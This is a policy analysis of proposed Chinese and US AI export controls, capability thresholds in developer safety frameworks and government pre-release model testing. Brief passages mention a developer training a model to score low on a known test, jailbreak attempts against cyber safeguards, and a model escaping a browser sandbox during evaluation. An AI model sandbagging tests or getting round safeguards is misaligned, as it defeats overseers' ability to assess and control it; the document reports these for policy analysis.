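On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that they could export only with a licence.

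For the core technology of large models the draft gives alternative tests, and meeting any one of them may be enough to bring a model under control:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model meets specified conditions for being among the world's leading models.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives the rank threshold as a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The Chinese ministries set their compute threshold at the same number of operations as BIS had, but their draft controls more than model weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list source code, model architecture and methods for speeding up training among the technologies covered, so a company might need a licence to share a training technique even if no model left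 the country.

News reports differ on whether the parameter test is tied to training on "important data", a category that China's internet regulator defines by the harm a leak could do to security, the economy or the public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) connects the two, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Shivam treat training on important data as a separate ground for control. On their reading, size alone would bring Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max under the controls, because both have at least the required number of parameters.

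Size and compute can point in opposite directions, as three invented models show:

| Invented model | Total parameters | Active on each token | Training tokens | Operations | At least 10²⁶? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| B | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| C | 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |

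Model C used about one-seventeenth as much computation as model B, yet it is the only one the size test covers. Parameters are easy to count, and anyone can check the number for an open model. But the number is a poor guide to danger, since small criminal groups are least able to run the largest open models. The size threshold will also become outdated, since Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters.

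A top-ten rule does not go out of date as models improve, because it always covers ten models. It also reflects a model's results, whatever methods its developer used. But leaderboards usually rank models after their release, which is too late for a pre-release assessment unless the developer or an official runs the benchmarks beforehand. A model can also drop out of the top ten because rivals have released better ones, even though it is no less capable. According to The Straits Times, the leaderboard's measures include usage and safety as well as performance. If so, a model could need a licence because it is popular or unusually safe.

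Other entries in the draft depend on measured performance. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) mentions systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98% accuracy, and AI-driven tools for writing malicious code that meet specified thresholds. An exporter has to test its product to determine whether such an entry covers it. The ministries thus used measures that are easy to obtain for general-purpose models, and performance figures for tools with a known purpose, where it is clearer what to test.

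### Exports, services and open weights under the draft

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's answers to reporters about which transfers would count as exports. Installing a controlled model on computers abroad would be an export, though a company using its own cloud servers there could get an automatic licence. Answering foreign users over a network would not be an export of the model's technology. The draft resembles the AI Diffusion Rule on this point, and both differ from the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

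Technology that is already public would stay outside the controls. Companies publishing new AI technology as open source would receive automatic licences, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that, according to the ministry, such exports could go ahead upon registration. The American rule gave officials no formal notice of an open release. Chinese officials would apparently receive notice, and so have a chance to examine the model before release, but the ministry mentioned no test in its answers, and approval would seemingly be almost immediate.

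Registration before export is the only part already in force. It applies when a company sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists what exporters must report: who they and the recipients are, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of the ministry requiring registration while a list was still in draft. It infers that officials want better data before they decide which exports to license, which fits the ministry's statement that registration would help it understand demand for these exports.

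The comment period closed on 15 November, and there is no sign that the ministries have since settled the list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described it as a draft on 17 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it a proposal on 3 December. Akin considered it unsettled which technologies are controlled and which activities companies must register. It is also unclear whether publishing weights under an open licence counts as licensing them for use abroad. If it does, a developer already has to register before publishing a listed model.

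### Whom to test, and whom to license

A trigger can select harmless models or miss dangerous ones, and the consequences depend on what happens to the models it selects. Suppose developers finish 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous. Ten of the 100 are above the compute line, including four of the dangerous ones. If models above the line need an export licence, and officials refuse by default, six harmless models are not exported. If models above the line only need to be tested, those six are delayed by the test but can then be exported. In both cases, the fifth dangerous model can be exported without a licence or a test.

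Officials could lower the compute threshold until it catches 20 models, including the fifth dangerous one. If the threshold decides which models are tested, they would have to run ten more tests, but if it decides which models need a licence, 15 harmless models would face refusal. A government that uses compute to choose models for testing can therefore set a much lower threshold than one that uses it to grant licences. It also needs a lower threshold, because no later step would catch a dangerous model that falls below it.

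For the same reason, it makes sense to let any one of several measures trigger testing, as the Chinese draft does. Officials can use compute and size to identify a model before its training ends. Preliminary benchmark scores, which developers usually collect anyway, can reveal a small model that performs unexpectedly well. Developers also have less reason to game the trigger when crossing it means a few weeks of testing instead of a probable refusal. Some will still try, which is an argument for letting officials require testing of a model that falls just short.

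The exemption for models weaker than the best open one is worth keeping in a rule that decides which models to test, since withholding such a model would prevent little harm. Officials could apply the exemption more accurately than the AI Diffusion Rule did by comparing the developer's benchmark scores with those of the open model. General benchmarks can miss specialized skills, so the exemption should not cover a model that its developer has trained for one, such as finding software flaws.

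A licence decision needs information that compute, size and rank don't provide. Officials who want to control an ability such as breaking into networks have to define it and specify how much is too much.

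## Defining the capability and setting the threshold

An ability such as hacking can go on the control list only after somebody turns it into a test with a threshold score. So far the developers of the largest models have done most of this work, in their own safety policies.

### From a harm to a test

The drafter of a threshold begins by choosing a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, an ability must be measurable and could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI excluded political persuasion because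 it did not meet these criteria. It also stopped tracking nuclear weapons as a main category, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

Gupta and Reddie define "AI weaponization" more broadly than OpenAI does and include psychological harm. A system that could produce enough propaganda to incite violence would need controls under their definition but not under OpenAI's.

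Next the drafter has to decide whom a model must help to cross the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets out separate biological and chemical thresholds for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree (CB-1), and for well-resourced teams (CB-2). The choice matters for export control because a foreign intelligence service already employs specialists, so a model that turns undergraduates into competent attackers may add little to what the service can do. A threshold based on novices is better suited to terrorists and criminals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for both novices and specialists by defining cyber offence to include either lower barriers to entry for attackers or a greater impact from their attacks.

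The drafter needs tasks that stand in for the harm, because nobody can test a model by letting it attack a real power grid. Gupta and Reddie criticize the WMDP benchmark, a set of test questions on weapons-related subjects, for measuring knowledge rather than skill. A model might answer detailed questions about the ingredients of a chemical weapon and still be unable to design a workable way to make one. They want each benchmark to specify its data, scoring, test conditions and hardware. In a cyber test, for example, officials could give the model deliberately flawed programs and record how quickly it finds the flaws and how often its attacks work. They would also have to specify whether the model can see the source code, because seeing it makes the task easier.

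The last step is to choose a cutoff. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it uses the experts' average score, 0.221. Mythos 5.1 passed all three marks, scoring 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks and 0.58 on the multiple-choice test, but Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. A model that scored 0.79 on the long tasks would hardly be safer than one that scored 0.81, but a licensing rule with a cutoff of 0.80 would have to treat them differently.

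### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed score on a fixed set of tasks. An exporter can run the test and an official can repeat it. But a score that seems high when officials choose it can soon become ordinary. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest) in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, so a 50% threshold would have covered only the later model.

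A test also cannot distinguish a model that gets the maximum score from a stronger one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports concerns about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen test problems or their answers in training. The company therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A law that based its threshold on the original test would have needed a new test and probably a new pass mark.

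A threshold can instead measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with the model than without it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.

The result depends heavily on that baseline. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20% can with today's free open-weight models, and 25% can with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only five over today's. Officials using the 2021 baseline would restrict a model that adds little to what anyone can download. But if the baseline is updated with each release, a series of published models could each add five points and pass, until most novices could complete the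 task.

Uplift is also slow to measure. Anthropic described an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but measuring the uplift would require comparable teams working without it.

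A third option is to compare the model with the best open or foreign one. The AI Diffusion Rule did this when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open model. Suppose a rule required a licence for any closed model that completed the British institute's simulated network attack more often than the best open model. If Kimi K3 were the best open model, the threshold would be one success in ten attempts. If someone then published a model that succeeded six times in ten, closed models that succeeded four or five times would no longer need a licence, although they would be as dangerous as before.

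That is sensible if the only aim is to withhold what foreigners cannot get elsewhere, but it lets the least careful developer in the world set everyone's standard. OpenAI's policy has a similar clause with some protection against this. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. Basing a rank on foreign closed models is also a problem because American officials can usually test only the version that the foreign company sells, with its safeguards on.

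The remaining option is to let experts judge from several kinds of evidence. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, but its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers all the evidence before it recommends a decision. This lets the committee discount a contaminated test or notice an ability that the tests missed.

The weakness is that the outcome can depend on a few people. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. An exporter classifying its own model would be tempted to rely on the third expert's rating. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But it noted that the company may have used fewer than ten experts in all,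 and it criticized Anthropic for not having a third party check the finding.

### The developers' thresholds as control-list entries

The cyber thresholds are closer to usable legal text than the biological ones:

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Could it become an ECCN? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Largely, with a simulated network and a set success rate |
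| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Partly, if the entry lists the systems |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Only through substitute tests or slow trials |
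| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons of that kind | Hardly, except as an official's finding about a particular model |

An entry based on High could specify a simulated network, the tools the model may use, a limit on computing power and a minimum number of successes. It would still cover only attacks that resemble the simulation.

For the Critical level, the drafter would have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "hardened" system must be. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break out of a browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI judged from these and other results that the model was at the Critical level. An exporter's lawyer might argue that one browser and one operating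 system are not "many" critical systems.

An official might also be unable to repeat the test. Once a browser's maker fixes the flaws that one model found, the next model is tested on a different version. Testing on the old version avoids this, but the next model's training data may by then include information about those flaws.

OpenAI has also acted before it was sure that a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and that it was pausing internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September. Export law could copy this by adding a provisional category for models that might have reached the threshold, but the entry would have to specify how much doubt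 is enough to place a model in that category.

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed the CB-1 threshold, so it treats its recent models as if they had, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to its transparency page. This caution requires extra filters and security. Under an export control, it could also lose the developer foreign customers, which would give the developer much less reason to be cautious about its own model.

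CB-2 shows how much a threshold can depend on its wording. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since 26 May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger TheZvi called this "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and objected to Anthropic calling it a clarification in a system card. In its version log, Anthropic (2026) says the update "revises" the threshold to fit the threat better.

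Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* stated in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not reach CB-2. Under the earlier wording, that level of help would have been a strong argument that the model did reach CB-2.

Anthropic published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. A threshold written into an ECCN would be more predictable but slower to correct, because BIS would have to amend a regulation to change it.

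Automated AI research is the hardest of these abilities to put on a control list. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which it has clarified to mean progress in what AI can do rather than in researchers' productivity. Researchers might work twice as fast but still have to wait for the same chips, so progress would less than double. Both tests require months of observation inside the developer's laboratory, so an outside examiner could not complete them before release. An ECCN would have to use shorter research tasks, and success on them might not lead to faster progress.

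### The secret threshold in Executive Order 14409

The American government has chosen to measure cyber capability but has so far published no definition of it. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, calls for a classified process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency makes the decision after consulting other officials. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* notes that the order does not cover AI governance outside cybersecurity. A model could therefore reach CB-2 and still not be a covered frontier model if its cyber capabilities were below the threshold.

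The order doesn't explain why it leaves out biology, but its text suggests that the main concern is defending American computers. It tells agencies to protect federal networks, sets up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and aims to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government wants defenders to have models that are good at hacking, preferably before attackers do. Cyber tests are also easier to score, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, while a full test of a biological weapon would require making one.

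The order also does not explain the secrecy. The best argument for secrecy is that published tests lose their value. Developers train models on internet text, which can include test problems and their answers. A developer that wants a low score can also train its model to do badly on a known test. OpenAI considered leaks a serious enough danger to build a private replacement for ExploitBench. The NSA's test might also reveal flaws in foreign systems that American agencies want to exploit, a concern OpenAI does not have.

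However, nobody outside the process can check a secret threshold or plan around it. A company deciding how to train its next model cannot tell whether the model will be covered. Outside researchers cannot point out flaws in the tests, which are often bad. Anthropic, for example, is retiring a test of whether models can evade DNA-synthesis screening because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a model can design something that would work biologically. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* makes a related complaint about the June order against Anthropic, which is that it is hard to tell which theory of control officials are applying when they decide in private and the facts are in dispute.

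The order reduces this problem a little by letting developers ask the government whether a model is covered and allowing officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The remaining uncertainty is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, where a company that guesses wrong breaks no law. It would be much harder to defend in an export control, where a wrong guess can bring a penalty.

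Most of the argument for secrecy concerns the test questions rather than the threshold. Officials could publish which abilities they test and the threshold for each, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. Gupta and Reddie similarly recommend openness about how a benchmark works and about overall results, with narrow redactions for security.

A published threshold on a hidden test means little by itself, so officials would also have to publish the scores of some well-known older models. A developer could then run its own tests on those models and its new one, and make a reasonable guess at the new model's official score. Some developers would use the same information to keep their models just under the threshold, but they could not train on the hidden problems.

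### A temporary entry on the control list

The 0Y521 series, the control list's holding category, lets officials publish a threshold before they are sure of it. According to Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies*, the category has separate codes for different kinds of items, including 0D521 for software and 0E521 for technology. BIS adds an item by publishing an amendment in the Federal Register.

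Under *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* (2026), as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Departments of Defense and State to list an item. They must find that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it. Each entry has an expiry date, after which the item falls into the residual class EAR99 unless BIS has renewed the entry or moved the item to a permanent one.

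An expiry date suits this subject because a test can become useless within months. The category would also be fairer than individual letters, because every developer could read the same entry. Mayer Brown, which suggested the idea in an analysis on Mondaq, saw its value in giving developers a common understanding of which thresholds concern the government.

But officials would still have to define the ability under this category. The regulation lets them describe an item by model number or in broader terms that need not single out one company. Listing Fable 5 by name would be quick, but Anthropic's competitors would learn nothing about their own models. They could learn a great deal from a description by ability, but officials would have to specify the tasks and levels that the government has kept secret.

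The conditions also fit some abilities better than others. A model that finds unknown software flaws plausibly gives American agencies an intelligence advantage. The United States has renounced biological weapons, so a model that helps make them gives the country no such advantage. Officials would probably have to justify controlling it on foreign policy grounds.

BIS would also have to specify what it was controlling. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter was the first time the Commerce Department had treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The firm also considered a narrower reading, that the government was concerned about the model's offensive output rather than the model itself. An entry for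 weights would cover a file sent abroad, whereas an entry for output would cover working attack code produced by any model, without restricting the model's other output.

### Capability with and without safeguards

A test can measure either what a model can do or what a user can get it to do with its safeguards in place. These are different legal definitions of capability, and they can give opposite results for the same weights.

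Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and is available only to people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. They count as one item if the definition is based on what the model can do, but as two if it is based on what users can get, in which case perhaps only Mythos 5.1 needs a licence.

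A rule might require a licence for any model that succeeds in at least five of ten attempts at a simulated network attack. A hypothetical model, H, succeeds seven times without safeguards but never when an ordinary user tries with safeguards in place.

| What happens to model H | Rule on what the model can do | Rule on what users can get |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use the safeguarded version over a network | Licence needed | No licence |
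| A foreign security firm gets a version with the filters off | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| The developer copies the weights to its own data centre abroad and keeps the filters on | Licence needed | No licence |
| Someone finds a way past the filters, and users now succeed six times in ten | Licence needed | Licence needed from that day |
| The developer blocks the method, and users' successes fall to zero | Licence needed | No licence again |

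The table assumes that network access counts as an export, which is disputed. On that assumption, if the rule is based on what the model can do, an accountant in Toronto can use H for spreadsheets only under a licence, even though she could not get it to produce an attack. If the rule is based on what users can get the model to do, her use needs no licence, but H's developer could become an unlicensed exporter on the day someone posts a method online for getting attacks out of H.

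The case for judging a model by what it can do is that its safeguards are fragile and its weights remain usable. Thieves who copy the weights do not have to run the developer's filters. Refusal training is part of the weights, but thieves can remove it as easily as users of open-weight models can. Gupta and Reddie's definition of a weaponizable system accounts for this by including harm that someone could achieve with only minor modifications.

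If a capability is defined by what users can access, the test result also depends on how hard the tester tries. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which testers try to get around the safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and can close suspicious accounts, so this is not an estimate of Astra's security. But a legal test would have to fix the number of attempts, because the result could depend on it.

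The developer can also change what users can get from a model without changing its weights. Anthropic's original safeguards for Fable 5 blocked more than those for Fable 5.1, which lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. If a rule were based on what users can get from a model, each such change might require a new classification.

The case for counting safeguards is that harm depends on what attackers actually obtain. A rule that ignores safeguards treats a carefully protected model the same as an unprotected one, so it gives developers no reason to protect their models. It would also cover more and more ordinary commerce, because the general-purpose models that are best at programming tend to be good at finding software flaws too.

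OpenAI's policy uses both measurements, for different decisions. Its testers first try to find out what the model can do, using a version that almost never refuses. If the model reaches High or Critical, the company then decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Astra reached Critical, and OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

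Export law could divide the work in the same way. The ECCN would describe what the model can do without safeguards, and a licence exception would permit network access for foreign users if the safeguards met a published standard. H would be a controlled item regardless of its safeguards. Sending its weights to anyone outside the developer's control would need a licence, but the accountant in Toronto could keep using it. If someone found a way past the filters, BIS could give the developer a fixed period to repair them before the exception lapsed. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence exception for weights had a similar structure.

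This arrangement is better than either definition alone, but it requires two tests. The first measures what H can do without safeguards, and the developer has to cooperate because the official needs a version that is never released to the public. The second checks whether the safeguards can be bypassed, which an official can try with an ordinary account.

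## How the US government gets access to unreleased models

Beginning in 2023, the US government required developers to report on their models. It later asked them for access to the models themselves but has not yet required it.

### A duty to report, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The legal basis for the requirement was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War and which lets the government collect information from companies for national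 defence.

The order required companies to report test results but not to hand over their models. A company could comply by reporting the results of weak tests, and the order gave officials who doubted those results no right to rerun the tests.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS whether it had trained a model above the compute threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent it detailed questions. The rule was not an export control, and BIS handled it because it already runs surveys of defence suppliers under the same Act. But the rule would have given BIS, which also maintains the control list, regular notice of the largest models while they were still in training.

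BIS never finalized the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the proposal's basis. No court had ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could support such a duty, so a president trying to revive the proposal would still face that question.

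### Agreements with individual companies

Voluntary access began while the reporting duty was still in force. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and did not include other leading developers.

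These agreements did not depend on Biden's order and outlasted it. The new administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI action plan.

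At the time, the centre's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials reportedly pushed out after four days. By October the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The agreements allow the centre to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. How much a tester learns depends on which version the developer supplies. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the testers had versions of the closed American models without safeguards.

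Where the model runs also affects whether the government can keep its test questions secret. If a tester uses the model over a network, every question goes to the developer's computers, and the developer could in principle read and keep it. That is acceptable for a published test but would compromise a secret one. To avoid this, the government has to run the model's weights on its own classified systems or get the developer to set up a sealed installation that the company's staff cannot monitor.

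When a developer hands over a model's weights, its most valuable file is kept in a government building. The Congressional Research Service warns that combining sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. A developer that agrees to network access but refuses to hand over weights may therefore simply be worried about theft.

Access under an agreement also lasts only as long as the company is willing to give it, which gives other governments reason to worry. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements too. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute said that month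 that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

### The order that Trump did not sign

In spring 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. It delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 organizations and experts in cyber defence so they could start fixing the flaws. Officials who had wanted as little oversight of AI as possible began to reconsider. By early May, according to press reports cited by Axios, the administration was considering an executive order that might include pre-clearance (government approval before release).

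Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. An earlier outline seen by Nextgov/FCW reporters gave the government 90 days to assess the most capable models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

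David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, reportedly led the opposition to the draft, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Washington Technology also attributes the postponement to industry worries about overregulation.

On 2 June Trump signed the revised order, Executive Order 14409, which cut the 90 days to 30. Sacks called this "a game changer", because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. He is right if developers normally have a month between finishing a model and releasing it, and can give the government access while their own staff complete their tests. Ninety days would have been much harder to fit in without a delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only about three months after GPT-5, and a 90-day review would have taken up most of that time.

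### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order gave three departments (Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of cyber capability and sets the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask whether a model that it is still developing is covered. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
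3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the Federal Register text, the 30 days in the third step end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. News reports often describe them as the last 30 days before public release, but public release is a later stage. If a developer gives the NSA a model on 1 March and trusted partners receive it on 31 March, the public might get it in April or in June, because the order doesn't specify how long partners have the model before the public does. The government may also get much less than a month, since 30 days is a maximum.

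Some critics doubt that the scheme is wholly voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". Breaking Defense likewise treats the NSA's assessment as the part that nobody can opt out of.

The NSA can test a model that is already on sale through an ordinary account, but before release it can run its benchmark only if the developer cooperates. A developer that does not cooperate can therefore avoid the label until release, when it is too late for the label to serve its main purpose of giving the government early access.

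Clause 3(c), the part of the order that export lawyers quote most, provides that nothing in "this section" authorizes a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This gives developers limited protection. Officials cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licence requirement, but section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have by law, including BIS's export powers under ECRA. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not sue to enforce clause 3(c).

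Clause 3(c) therefore did not legally prevent the export order against Anthropic ten days later, although a developer that had read the clause as a promise would have felt misled.

CAISI, which held all five agreements with developers, does not appear in section 3. The Commerce Department is only one of several parties that the three lead departments consult, and it acts "through the Director" of NIST. Washington Technology reports that this phrase was added late, citing a copy of the earlier draft that Politico obtained. As a result, the same models now have two voluntary channels, one through a civilian testing centre and the other through an intelligence agency.

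The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design could fail if large developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

The framework for developers was due on 1 August 2026. An official announced that it was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the White House did not publish it. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is unclassified, unlike the benchmarks and thresholds. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unavailable in September.

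The order calls for the framework to include rules on confidentiality, protection against insiders, and how the government may use a developer's intellectual property. Reading these rules would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test, so the argument for keeping test questions secret does not apply to them. A developer would want to read them before handing over its weights.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the text. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose developers know the least about the framework.

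On 4 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its oversight of new models and requested an answer within 30 days. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces the letter. The senators asked which agency evaluates risk and which one decides, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could contest a finding. They also asked what authority officials have to request changes to a model when the company faces an export control if it refuses.

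The possibility of an export order bears on how voluntary the framework is. A company that keeps its model from the NSA breaks no law, but since June 2026 it has known that the Commerce Department can cut off its foreign customers overnight. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 following talks with the administration. This does not prove that anyone threatened OpenAI, which had its own reasons to be careful. Still, a developer considering refusal must weigh the chance of an export order against the inconvenience of a test.

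The secrecy also led to a lawsuit. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that federal agencies had been sued over the framework, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticized the lack of information about how the government tests models. The allegation, so far unproven, is that secrecy could hide corruption or political manipulation of AI systems. The government will find this hard to rebut while the framework is unpublished.

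### The September accord and the position in December 2026

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Officials met them on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will check that the models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have had its compliance reviewed by an independent board committee.

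None of these milestones gives government testers access to a model, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The accord is aimed at models that misbehave on their own, while export controls address what foreign users could do with them.

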